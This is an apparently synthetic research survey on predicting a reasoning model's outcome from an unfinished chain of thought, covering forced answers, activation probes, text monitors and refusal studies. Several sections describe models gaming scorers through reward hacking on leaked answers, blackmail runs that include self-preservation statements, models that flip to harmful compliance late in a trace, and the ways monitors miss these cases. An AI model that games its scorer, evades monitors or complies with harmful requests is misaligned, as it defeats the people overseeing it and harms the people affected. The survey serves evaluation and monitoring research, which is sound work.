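# Judging what a model would have done from an unfinished reasoning trace

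## What an unfinished reasoning trace leaves open

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it produces an outcome. The outcome may be an answer, a refusal or, if the model can use tools, an action such as sending an email or editing a file. Safety evaluators put a model in a situation where it could do harm, run it many times and count how often the outcome is harmful. Some runs stop before any outcome appears, and the evaluator then has to judge what the model would have done.

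Take an invented case. A user asks for help getting into a former partner's email account, and the model begins to reason:

> The user wants to get into an ex-partner's email. They say it's to recover shared photos, which may be true. It's still someone else's account, and I can't check consent. On the other hand, they already have the phone that receives the reset codes, so I could

The text ends there. The next words might have been "walk them through the reset", in which case the run would have counted as compliance, or "be helping someone take over an account", followed by a refusal.

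Evaluation software often gives unfinished runs a score by default. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, still scores runs that hit a limit, and according to UK AISI's *Setting Limits* that score is nearly always "incorrect". On a mathematics test, this default understates what the model can do. On a test for harmful compliance, an unfinished run can pass as safe because a scorer that searches an empty response for harmful instructions finds none.

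### How a trace comes to be unfinished

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Reasoning models typically write a marker that opens the reasoning, the reasoning itself, a marker that closes it, and then the answer. The reasoning can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*. OpenAI does not show users the raw reasoning, but provides a summary if they ask for one.

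The token budget, the limit on how much text a run may produce, usually has to cover both the reasoning and the answer, so a long trace can use it up before the answer begins. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with reasoning switched on and a budget of 256 tokens. Every response ran out of budget, and the average answer length was zero tokens. Accuracy was still 8.4%, presumably because the scoring script found some correct answers in the unfinished reasoning. Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026) attributes the problem to evaluators' familiar habit of copying a limit from a setup without reasoning, where it was ample.

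A larger token budget helps when a trace is unfinished because the budget was too small. Verma also tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that need fairly short solutions. Raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens cut the share of truncated responses from 59.2% to 0.2%, and accuracy rose from 51.55% to 93.18%. But some traces would not finish under any budget. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the reasoning versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B never ended their reasoning on a non-trivial fraction of prompts.

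A model can also cut its own reasoning short by emitting the special end token that stops generation. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, separated these cases from responses that hit the token limit. They tested Olmo-3-7B, an open-weight model that they had fine-tuned on chemistry answers without reasoning traces. On GSM8K, 55.1% of responses broke off during the reasoning, but only 0.4% of responses had reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens. On chemistry questions, 41.8% of responses broke off during the reasoning, and nearly all of these (39.8% of responses) had reached the limit. A higher limit might have let some of the chemistry responses finish, but it would have helped almost none of the GSM8K ones. Because the fine-tuning had damaged the model, these rates don't show how often an intact model stops early.

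Finally, the evaluator may stop a run for reasons unrelated to the length of the trace, and a larger token budget does not prevent these stops. Inspect lets evaluators cap a run's clock time, messages, model calls and dollar cost. A developer may also have a monitor that halts a run when it starts to look dangerous, in which case the stop itself is evidence of where the run was heading.

Unfinished traces look alike on the page, but logs can record why each one stopped. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists the codes that its interface attaches to each successful response, including one for a refusal and another for a full context window (the most text the model can handle at once), which developers should treat as truncation. OpenAI's interface marks an unfinished response as "incomplete" and gives the reason. If evaluators discard these codes, they can't tell later which unfinished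 runs a larger budget might have completed.

### Three questions about the same prefix

The prefix is the text up to the break. An evaluator can ask what the model would answer if it had to answer now, what it would do if it could go on reasoning, or what it has already decided internally, regardless of what the text shows. People often confuse these questions, but their answers can differ for the same prefix.

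An evaluator can get an immediate answer, called a forced answer, by closing the reasoning, adding a phrase such as "the final answer is" and letting the model complete it. To see what the model would do if it went on, the evaluator can instead sample a natural continuation by feeding the prefix back and letting the model write until it stops by itself. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, used both methods on the same prefixes. One of their problems was the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which equals −50. They cut a trace by Qwen3-32B after its first tenth and sampled eight natural continuations, all of which reached −50, while the forced answer was 50.

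The pattern held across their set of 500 mathematics problems. A tenth of the way through the trace, at least six of eight continuations were correct on 70% of problems, while the forced answer was correct on 34%. Wang and Zhu's explanation is that the model would not have written the forcing phrase at that point, and that the phrase pushes it into reporting a half-finished calculation. These figures do not carry over directly to the email case, because the choice between helping and refusing has no right answer to recover. The same mechanism might still apply, so that forcing an answer after "so I could" produces a stock refusal even if most continuations would have ended in compliance, or the reverse.

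The internal question requires access to the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each token. Researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the outcome from these activations. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model would call a tool. They recorded the activations x at a fixed position in many runs, labelled each run by whether a tool call followed, and fitted weights w so that σ(w·x), a number between 0 and 1, estimated the probability of a call. Across two models and two benchmarks, probes applied before the first reasoning token predicted the choice with an AUROC above 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These early predictions matched the predictions at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

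In other models, the decision seems to form later. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that must choose whether to intervene or hold back. For most of the reasoning, probes did little better than a text-only baseline, but they reached an AUROC of 0.976 once the reasoning was over.

A probe that predicts a model's answer from an unfinished trace may be detecting the name the model is about to write, not a decision. Anyone who infers a decision from a probe has to rule this out first. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out that just before a model writes a candidate answer's name, its activations must contain what it needs to write that name. They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidates and took the activations right before it first mentioned a wrong one. A probe for the next name was right 96.6% of the time. A second probe, trained on the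 same activations to predict the final answer, was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. With Qwen3-8B on exam questions, however, the final answer was easier to predict than the next name. The two experiments used different models, tasks and types of probe, so they don't show what made the difference.

Asking what the model would have done means asking how it would have continued without intervention. Forced answers and probe readings are evidence about that continuation, but how good the evidence is has to be tested.

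### Why "would have done" is usually a probability

The natural continuation question has an exact form. Let h be the prefix, and let Y equal 1 if the run ends in the outcome of interest, say compliance, and 0 otherwise. The continuation probability is

q = P(Y = 1 | h),

with the model, the sampling settings and the environment held fixed. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, define the same quantity for task success and give it a practical reading: q is the frequency of the outcome that one would see by running many continuations from the same prefix under the same conditions. It is not the model's own statement of how confident it is. Nor does it have to climb steadily toward 0 or 1, since one new sentence can send it either way.

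In the email trace, suppose that after "so I could" the model turns to the reset instructions 60% of the time, and 90% of those runs end in compliance. The other 40% of the time it turns to the risk, and 5% of those runs comply anyway. The probability of compliance is then q = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56. Once the model has written the next few words, q becomes 0.90 or 0.05. If the trace stops before then, there is no fact about which way the run would have gone, because the random draw that would have decided it never happened. An evaluator with full knowledge of the model's weights could work out that q is 0.56, but not how this run would have ended.

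The value of q depends on all the fixed conditions. Changing the temperature (the setting that controls how random the draws are), a tool, or a simulated colleague in the scenario can change q. If the software always picks the most likely token, q is in principle either 0 or 1, but small differences in computation can still change the text. When Verma swapped only the attention backend, one component of the software that runs the model, the output changed on 39 to 55% of prompts.

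q often lies between 0 and 1. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per prompt from four open-weight models on six behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and obedience to instructions planted in the input. Depending on the model and the behaviour, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced both outcomes. Their results also suggest that a small change in wording may move q. On one prompt from a refusal test, a trace that opened with "Okay, so I need to" led to compliance 70% of the time, while one that opened with "Alright, so I need to" led to it 40% of the time. Each figure is based on only ten continuations, so this gap could be chance, but chance is a much less plausible explanation for the wide spread across whole datasets.

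The outcome can also remain uncertain well into the reasoning. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), roughly a third of the ambiguous prefixes still had success rates between 0.3 and 0.6 after eight continuations. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Thought Branches* that a single trace is not enough to interpret a reasoning model, because the model defines a distribution of traces. Estimating q therefore requires sampling. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) uses sixteen continuations per prefix, and Macar and colleagues use a hundred per sentence in their blackmail scenarios.

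"Usually" is still the right word, because all ten of Kortukov and colleagues' samples agreed on many prompts. Saying that the model would have refused, or would have complied, does little harm where q is very close to 0 or 1.

### Predicting the outcome, and scoring the prediction

Sampling takes a lot of compute, so evaluators look for predictors that need less, such as probes and text monitors. A text monitor is a person or a second model that reads the trace and predicts the outcome from the words.

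A text monitor depends on faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reflects what determines the outcome. In the standard failure, someone adds a misleading hint to the question and the model switches its answer to match, but the trace barely changes and never mentions the hint. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, break faithfulness into three requirements. The trace should be sufficient, so that someone who knows it can tell what the answer will be; complete, so that the prompt adds nothing further about the answer once the trace is known; and necessary, so that changing the trace would change the answer. They found that when a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of traces and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in only 54.3%.

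An unfinished trace can fail the first requirement even if it is faithful, because the model has not yet written the sentence that would have decided the outcome. A monitor may also give weight to the wrong sentence. When Macar and colleagues removed statements of self-preservation from traces that led to blackmail, the distribution of outcomes hardly changed.

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, is a poor way to compare predictors when the outcome is rare. If 10 runs in 1,000 end in sabotage, a monitor that always predicts "no sabotage" is 99% accurate and catches nothing. Three other measures are common:

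- **AUROC** is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The monitor that never varies its prediction gets 0.5.
- **F1** combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of harmful runs caught) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A monitor that catches nothing gets 0.
- **The Brier score** is the average of (p − Y)², where p is the predicted probability, so lower is better. On average it is lowest when p equals q.

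AUROC depends only on how predictions are ranked. Dividing every prediction by ten leaves it unchanged, even though the predicted amount of harm falls by 90%. AUROC is therefore acceptable for choosing which runs a person should review first, but useless for estimating how often a model would have done harm, which requires probabilities on the right scale. The Brier score tests the scale, but it also gives the lazy monitor in the sabotage example a seemingly good score of 0.01. It is meaningful only when compared with the score from always predicting the base rate, which is 0.0099 in that example.

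Variation between runs also limits how accurate any such prediction can be. If q, the probability of compliance, is 0.56, a forecaster who knows it exactly and predicts compliance will still be wrong in 44% of runs. Kortukov and colleagues avoided this limit by testing their probes against the share of continuations that showed the behaviour, instead of against one run's outcome. By this measure, the probes picked the more likely behaviour 64 to 91% of the time.

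## The view that the outcome is settled early

If models settled on an outcome early and spent the rest of the trace explaining it, evaluators could force an answer where the trace broke off and score that as the outcome, instead of sampling many continuations. The main evidence for this view comes from finished traces. Researchers cut a trace at many points, force an answer at each one, and look for the commitment point, after which the forced answer no longer changes. If the commitment point usually comes early, most unfinished traces will already have passed it.

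### The original truncation test

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used this method to test whether reasoning is post hoc, meaning that the model writes it after its conclusion is fixed. They sampled 100 traces per question from a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each trace after every sentence, asked for the most likely answer at each point, and recorded how often it matched the answer after the full trace.

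Plotting this agreement against the share of the trace the model had seen gives a curve. The area above the curve is 0 if the model would have given the same answer from the start, and it grows as the reasoning matters more. The area was 0.02 on easy school science questions and 0.44 on algebra word problems. On the three sets with the smallest areas, the trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% on algebra. Reasoning sometimes changed answers without improving accuracy much. A set of logic questions had the second-largest area, even though reasoning raised accuracy on it by only one percentage point.

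Larger models relied on the trace less. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. The larger model may have already been able to answer more of the questions. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) applied the test to three families of open models and suggested a similar confound, that larger models may already have the knowledge in the trace stored in their weights. Early agreement on questions that are easy for a model is therefore weak evidence about harder ones.

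A forced answer can also stay the same while the model becomes more or less sure of it. *LIFT* (2025) uses a version of the test that can detect this:

s = log p(a | question, full trace) − log p(a | question, prefix),

where a is the answer. Suppose that a has a probability of 0.9 after the full trace and 0.6 after the prefix. The most likely answer is a in both cases, so a test that looks only at the top answer finds no change, but s is 0.41. If the evaluator samples answers instead of taking the most likely one, 40% of those from the prefix will be something else.

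Lanham and colleagues' traces averaged four sentences. Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens and so have far more room to change course, which means the early results may not apply to them.

### Reasoning models on questions with a definite answer

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced reasoning models to answer after every sentence of their traces. Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed on only 32% of questions, averaged over four kinds of task. After the last change, the model wrote about 760 more tokens.

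These averages hide large differences between tasks. Forced answers often flicker for a sentence or two, so Datta and colleagues also produced smoothed results, which count a change only if the new answer lasts for several sentences. For Qwen3-4B, these were:

| Task | Questions on which the forced answer changed | Average tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing one tool from a list | 1% | 856 |
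| Multiple-choice questions | 33% | 867 |
| Writing a search query | 37% | 107 |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 77% | 1,193 |

The choice of tool was nearly always the same with no reasoning as at the end of the trace, which fits Esakkiraja and colleagues' finding that a probe can predict tool calls before the first reasoning token. In mathematics, the first forced answer stayed the same to the end on fewer than a quarter of problems, but about half of the tokens still came after the answer last changed. On three harder benchmarks, between 32% and 67% of the tokens came after the last change.

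Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied how models arrive at the final answer. At each sentence they recorded the forced answer and the model's confidence in it, measured as a probability. They set a threshold halfway between the confidence with no reasoning and the confidence after the full trace, and used it to sort the steps into three stages:

- **No-guess:** confidence is at or below the threshold.
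- **Mid-guess:** confidence is above the threshold, but the answer differs from the eventual one.
- **Final-guess:** confidence is above the threshold, and the answer matches the eventual one.

Models tend to move to a final guess abruptly. In traces by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the largest single rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence that produces it the commitment boundary. The boundary came 13–23% of the way through the trace in Google's Gemma 4 26B and 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b. In all the traces they analysed, confidence then stayed above the threshold until the end.

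They also tested whether the text after the boundary still mattered by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when they changed 20% of the numbers before it. When they changed half of the numbers, the figures were 72% and 27%. The later text clearly had less influence, but changing half of its numbers still changed more than a quarter of the answers. The comparison may also understate the later text's importance, because the model could still read the intact earlier reasoning when the later numbers were changed, whereas in the other condition it had only the corrupted prefix.

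The commitment point can come much later on hard questions. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, measured it in R1-Qwen-32B, a version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. It most often came almost immediately on factual questions, about 80% of the way through the trace on school-level and competition mathematics, and about 90% of the way through on the two hardest sets. Scalena and colleagues found that the timing depended more on the model than on the task, but they had excluded questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which removes many of the cases where the answer is fixed from the start.

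Some predictions are possible even before the model has an answer. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) trained a probe on Qwen3-8B's activations at the first four reasoning tokens. The probe predicted, with an AUROC of 0.84, whether the model would solve a mathematics problem. But a probe can do this by recognising hard problems, even if the model hasn't settled on an answer. Half of David's problems were easy and half were hard, and the model solved 85% of the easy ones and 32% of the hard ones. The AUROC fell to 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group.

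David also capped every response at 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 traces reached that limit. If the scoring counted unfinished responses as wrong, the probe was partly predicting which traces would reach the limit. Such a prediction would be a poor guide to what the model would have concluded with a higher limit.

### Refusal and compliance

A math problem has a right answer that the model can gradually work out. A decision to help or refuse may form differently. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It studied four open-weight reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B). The prompts included harmful requests, many of them written to get around safety training, and harmless requests that look harmful. Four safety classifiers judged each final response, and a response counted as a refusal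 if at least three agreed.

Ri and colleagues first trained a probe on each model's activations at the first token of the trace. The probe predicted refusal or compliance with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliances, was between 76% and 88%, where chance is 50%. As a control, they trained a second classifier on the text of the first token alone. Its performance was close to chance, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.60 when they pooled all the prompts, so the opening word alone can't explain the probe's performance.

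The control leaves another explanation open. The model has processed the whole prompt before it produces its first reasoning token. If some kinds of request nearly always lead to refusal, a probe can score well by recognising the kind of request. Ri and colleagues generated only one response per prompt for this test, so the test doesn't show whether the probe could distinguish runs that end in refusal from runs that end in compliance on the same prompt. Kortukov and colleagues found that many prompts produce both outcomes, and evaluators most need help with those prompts.

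The activations of refusing and complying runs differed clearly at the first token, became harder to separate through the middle of the trace, and separated again at the end. A decision that the model made once and then kept would not obviously produce this pattern. But activations in the middle of a trace also represent whatever the model is writing about, which could hide a decision that was still there.

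A second experiment held the prefix fixed. For each prompt, Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces and cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. They then sampled eight final responses from every prefix and computed q, the share that were refusals. Their measure, which they call continuation variance, is

E[4q(1 − q)],

where E means the average over prefixes. A prefix contributes 0 if all eight responses agree. The factor of 4 makes the maximum 1, which a prefix reaches when half of its responses are refusals. If every response were a fair coin flip, the average with eight responses per prefix would be 0.875, because eight flips often split unevenly.

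After only 20% of the trace, the continuation variance was below 0.2 in all four models, and it fell further as the prefix grew. An average of 0.2 could mean that about 95% of the responses from every prefix agreed, or that roughly three-quarters of the prefixes were completely settled and the rest were evenly split. The difference matters to an evaluator judging one particular prefix.

Ri and colleagues also looked at passages where the model appears to switch between refusal and compliance. In the email trace at the start of this report, "I can't check consent" leans toward refusal, and the remark that the user already has the phone leans toward compliance. Three language models labelled the stance of each sentence in traces from 500 prompts. Between 15% and 34% of traces, depending on the model, contained at least one switch. For each switch, Ri and colleagues sampled 100 final responses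 from the text before it and 100 from the text after it.

Between 71% and 92% of the swings had no statistically significant effect on the share of refusals. About three-quarters of all swings came when at least 95% of the responses already agreed. When a swing did have a significant effect, it nearly always moved the responses in the direction the text suggested. Some of the other swings may have had modest effects, since 100 responses on each side are usually too few to detect a change from 50% to 60%. Still, these results give serious reason to doubt that the back-and-forth in a trace like the email one shows the outcome was open.

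There is a strong case that the outcome is settled early for many requests. For a typical prompt in these experiments, the response was already consistent when the model was forced to answer after the first fifth of the trace, and most of the visible weighing of reasons after that did not change it.

### Whether a stable outcome is final

The continuation variance does not directly show what the model would have done if it had kept reasoning. Ri and colleagues appear to have closed the reasoning at the cut, although they write of "continuations". They describe sampling "final responses" from each prefix, and in a related experiment they say that the model had to produce a final answer at that point. If they did close the reasoning, their q is the rate of refusal among forced answers, which can differ from the continuation probability, as Wang and Zhu's mathematics results showed.

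The measure can therefore stay low while outcomes change. Suppose that in ten traces, every response forced after 20% of the reasoning is a refusal. By the end, three of the traces produce only compliant responses, and the other seven still produce only refusals. The continuation variance is zero at both 20% and 100%, although 30% of the outcomes changed in between. Ruling this out would require comparing each trace's early response with its own final response.

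Two of Ri and colleagues' other results suggest that some outcomes change with reasoning. They sampled 32 responses to each prompt with reasoning switched on and 32 with it switched off. Reasoning reversed the majority outcome on 3–30% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful. They also forced answers after different fractions of the trace and found that most of the models complied more often as they reasoned for longer, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more often. Forcing an answer early would therefore tend to understate harmful compliance in most of these models and overstate it in GPT-OSS-20B. Making the models reason past their natural stopping point changed little, which suggests that outcomes had settled by that point, though not necessarily early.

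Researchers can locate the commitment point only in hindsight, which is a further problem for an evaluator with an unfinished trace. Datta and colleagues know which change of answer was the last one because they have the rest of the trace. Scalena and colleagues can separate a mid-guess from a final guess only by comparing it with the eventual answer. The mid-guesses in gpt-oss-20b's mathematics traces had an average probability of 0.69, so low confidence would not reliably identify them. Nobody can calculate where 20% of the trace falls until the trace has ended.

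Liu and Wang tested stability alone as a rule for stopping early. They forced an answer after each chunk of reasoning and stopped the model once it had given the same answer a fixed number of times in a row. On factual questions, this raised R1-Qwen-32B's accuracy from 35.0% to 38.4%. On school-level word problems, accuracy fell only slightly, from 89.4% to 87.6%. On competition mathematics, it fell from 91% to 55%, and on the harder AIME problems from 73.3% to 13.3%. In both of these cases, the model would often have changed an answer it had given several times.

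Methods that use the model's activations can do better. When Liu and Wang trained a classifier on activations to decide when to stop, accuracy on the same competition problems was 90%, although the classifier cut only 17% of the tokens. A similar probe by Datta and colleagues saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. These averages are good enough for saving compute but less reassuring for a safety evaluation, where the few runs whose outcome would have changed may be the harmful ones. In one of Scalena and colleagues' tests, the probe marked an answer as final too early on 21% of traces.

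Nearly all of this evidence also comes from traces that finished. In Ri and colleagues' experiments, at most 0.88% of responses reached the limit of 16,384 reasoning tokens. In a run that goes far beyond the usual length, the model may have had trouble settling, so results from finished runs may overstate how settled the model is in such a run.

### Reasoning that matters late

Some studies remove or damage individual steps instead of cutting the trace short. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence at a time from the written reasoning of 16 models and checked whether the answer changed. On GSM8K, the share of sentences whose removal changed the answer, which they call "step necessity", was 88% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 91–93% for two models derived from DeepSeek-R1, but 9% for GPT-5.4 and 5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

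If nearly every sentence is necessary, the answer can't have been fixed before the model wrote them. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the high figures to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. That explanation is uncertain because developers disclose little about how they train their models, and the researchers classified one model, Grok-4, by its behaviour. OpenAI also does not release o4-mini's raw reasoning, so the sentences the researchers deleted for that model presumably came from an explanation it wrote afterwards.

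Low step necessity is also weaker evidence for early settlement than it seems. Deleting one sentence from Kimi-K2.5's mathematical reasoning changed the answer only about 1% of the time, yet the model solved 96% of the problems with step-by-step reasoning and 2% without it. The answer depended on the reasoning as a whole, and other sentences could make up for a missing one. A cut removes all the later sentences, so step necessity can be low even when an early cut would lead to a wrong answer.

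How much a model's answer depends on its reasoning also varies with the kind of question. Basu and Chakraborty wrote short film reviews with conflicting cues, such as bad acting and a good story. On these, step necessity was 28–35% for three models whose answers to ordinary reviews had mostly not depended on their steps. Borderline safety requests also contain conflicting considerations, so models may depend on their reasoning more for these than for clear-cut requests. No one has shown this directly for refusal, but the possibility is a reason for caution about averages over whole benchmarks.

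Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step, removed everything after it, and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. The effect was largest for steps 70–85% of the way through the reasoning. Ye and colleagues emphasise that steps after this point add little, but their result also means that an evaluator with only the first half of the reasoning would lack its most influential part. The evidence is limited because the three models were older chat and coding models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and the reasoning was short. On arithmetic, the effect peaked at step five of six, which is unsurprising because the step just before an answer is likely to matter most in such a short calculation.

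In safety evaluations, a late change can matter most. Yin and colleagues (2025), as described by Ri and colleagues, found that many poorly aligned reasoning models identify a harmful prompt and lean toward refusal for most of the trace, but their tendency to refuse drops sharply just before they respond. An evaluator with an unfinished trace from such a model would probably predict a refusal and be wrong. This finding is compatible with Ri and colleagues' results from early probes, because a probe can rank prompts well on average and still miss the runs that change at the end.

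### Early success as a sign of reward hacking

How early a model can produce its answer may also show how it reached that answer. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, use this to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. They argue that models hack when hacking is easier than the task. A model that copies a leaked answer doesn't need its reasoning, however long and plausible, so it should be able to earn the reward from a short prefix of the trace.

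Their method, TRACE, works as follows:

1. Cut the trace after various percentages of its length.
2. Close the reasoning at each cut and force the model to answer. In mathematics, Wang and colleagues sample five answers per cut.
3. Score the answers with the same flawed scorer that the model could exploit, and take the average reward.
4. Plot the average reward against the percentage of the trace, and compute the area under the curve.

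The area is 0.9 if the reward jumps from 0 to 1 after 10% of the trace, and 0.1 if it jumps after 90%. Wang and colleagues assume that the model did not hack before training, so they flag a response if its area is larger than the same model's average before training.

They tested this by training small Qwen2.5 models on tasks with deliberate loopholes. In one task, the correct answer to a mathematics problem appeared in the prompt disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the scorer accepted any negative number. To find out which responses depended on the leaked ID, they replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed. Some traces that exploited a loophole looked like honest attempts. In one, the model worked through a counting problem and made a mistake that happened to lead to the leaked answer.

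On mathematics problems with and without leaked answers, TRACE identified the hacked responses of a 3-billion-parameter model with an F1 close to 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter text monitor levelled off at about 0.7. On programming tasks, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter text monitor scored less than 0.1. Trace length did not help identify hacking, because it changed in similar ways in models that hacked and models that didn't.

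TRACE can separate the two groups only if honest reasoning settles late. In Wang and colleagues' mathematics experiments, models trained without the loophole needed most of the trace to earn the reward. When a model had to work a problem out, an early answer was unusual enough to be suspicious. These results count against a general claim that reasoning models settle early.

An evaluator can't compute the full TRACE score for an unfinished trace, because the percentages depend on the trace's final length. Forcing the model to answer from the part that exists could still be useful. If it gives the correct answer to a very hard problem after a few sentences of reasoning, the evaluator has a reason to check whether the answer leaked into the prompt.

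A high score can also have causes other than hacking. A model may keep writing after it has solved an easy problem, which Wang and colleagues call overthinking, and this raises the score. They also found that models rely less on their reasoning when they can guess from a list of options. Choosing whether to refuse or comply is close to choosing from a list of two options, so an early decision in a safety test is much weaker evidence of a shortcut than an early answer to a hard mathematics problem.

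## The view that the text misleads and internal signals predict better

Forcing a model to answer from an unfinished trace requires running it again. An evaluator who has only a log must guess from the text, and people and text monitors often guess badly. Probes on the model's activations have done better in several experiments. If that advantage is general, evaluators should give more weight to activations than to the apparent direction of the reasoning. Anyone with the model's weights can recover the activations by feeding the saved text back through the model.

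### Predicting refusal from text and from activations

The most direct comparison is in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025). The study used five open-weight reasoning models. Three were s1.1 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained to reason on 1,000 science and mathematics traces from DeepSeek-R1. The other two were smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 samples. None of the five had received further safety training after learning to reason, and they often complied with harmful requests. The requests came from three refusal benchmarks, with 313 from StrongReject, 450 from SORRY-Bench and 200 from HarmBench.

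They built their data as follows:

1. The model reasoned within a fixed thinking budget and then responded.
2. Chan and colleagues split the trace into sentences and removed them from the end, one at a time.
3. After each removal, the model wrote a new final response based on the sentences that were left.
4. The benchmark's automated judge labelled each response safe or unsafe.

A trace of 30 sentences therefore gives 30 labelled examples. With a budget of 500 tokens, s1.1-7B produced 10,263 examples from the StrongReject requests.

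The probe was a logistic regression on the activations at the last token of each prefix. Chan and colleagues compared it with three kinds of text monitor. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, predicted from the request and the trace whether the response would be unsafe. They trained ModernBERT, a smaller language model, on labelled examples to make the same prediction. They also ran the benchmarks' own harm classifiers on the trace and counted a "harmful" result as a prediction of an unsafe response.

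They measured F1 with safe responses as the class to detect, since these were the minority. The results for s1.1-7B with a 500-token budget, multiplied by 100, were:

| Method | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at the base rate | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| ModernBERT | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Harm classifier on the whole trace | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
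| Probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

The probe also had the highest F1 on the other four models, where it led the best text method by 6 to 12 points on StrongReject.

F1 depends on the cutoff that turns a score into a prediction, so a method can lose because its cutoff is bad. Chan and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all cutoffs. By this measure, the probe had a large lead for s1.1-7B and a clear one for s1.1-32B, but almost none for s1.1-14B (58.6 against 58.4). On the Llama model, a harm classifier that looked for the worst paragraph beat the probe by 61.1 to 54.2. For some models, then, the text of the traces contained about as much usable information as the probe found, but poor cutoffs kept the text methods from using it well.

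People did no better than the text monitors. Seven computer science graduate students predicted the outcomes of 60 traces. Those who first received 100 labelled examples had an average F1 of 52, and those who received none had 57. The examples clearly didn't help much, though seven people are too few to show that they did harm. The probe, trained on the same 100 examples, had the highest F1 of any method. The students' accuracy was 76–78%, but up to three-quarters of responses are unsafe, so always predicting "unsafe" could score nearly as well.

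Some students later said they had relied on the trace's length or on words such as "illegal", neither of which was consistently related to the outcome. In one s1.1 trace, the model wrote that the task was illegal and that it shouldn't respond, but then gave the harmful instructions.

### Predicting a response further ahead

An evaluator with an unfinished trace needs to predict a response that may be many sentences away. In Chan and colleagues' terms, the *prior* is the number of sentences the probe has seen, and the *foresight* is the number still to come before the response. If the probe sees the first 20 sentences of a 70-sentence trace, the prior is 20 and the foresight is 50.

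One test used s1.1-7B with a budget of 4,000 tokens. Given 30 to 40 sentences of reasoning, probes predicted the response 50 sentences ahead with an F1 of 50–60. Given five sentences or fewer, their F1 fell to 35–40 for distant responses. A separate probe was trained for each combination of sentences seen and sentences ahead. Surprisingly, probes trained only to predict the response the model would give immediately did better, even for distant responses. This suggests that the response a model would give now often resembles the one it will give later, which fits the view that outcomes settle early.

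When Chan and colleagues varied the share of the trace instead, the probe's F1 rose roughly in a straight line, from about 50 with none of the trace to 75–80 with all of it. They estimate that a reliable prediction needs about half of the trace. GPT-4.1-nano and the harm classifiers also scored about 50 on StrongReject, even after reading whole traces. Much of the probe's success therefore comes from what the model computes from the request before it starts reasoning.

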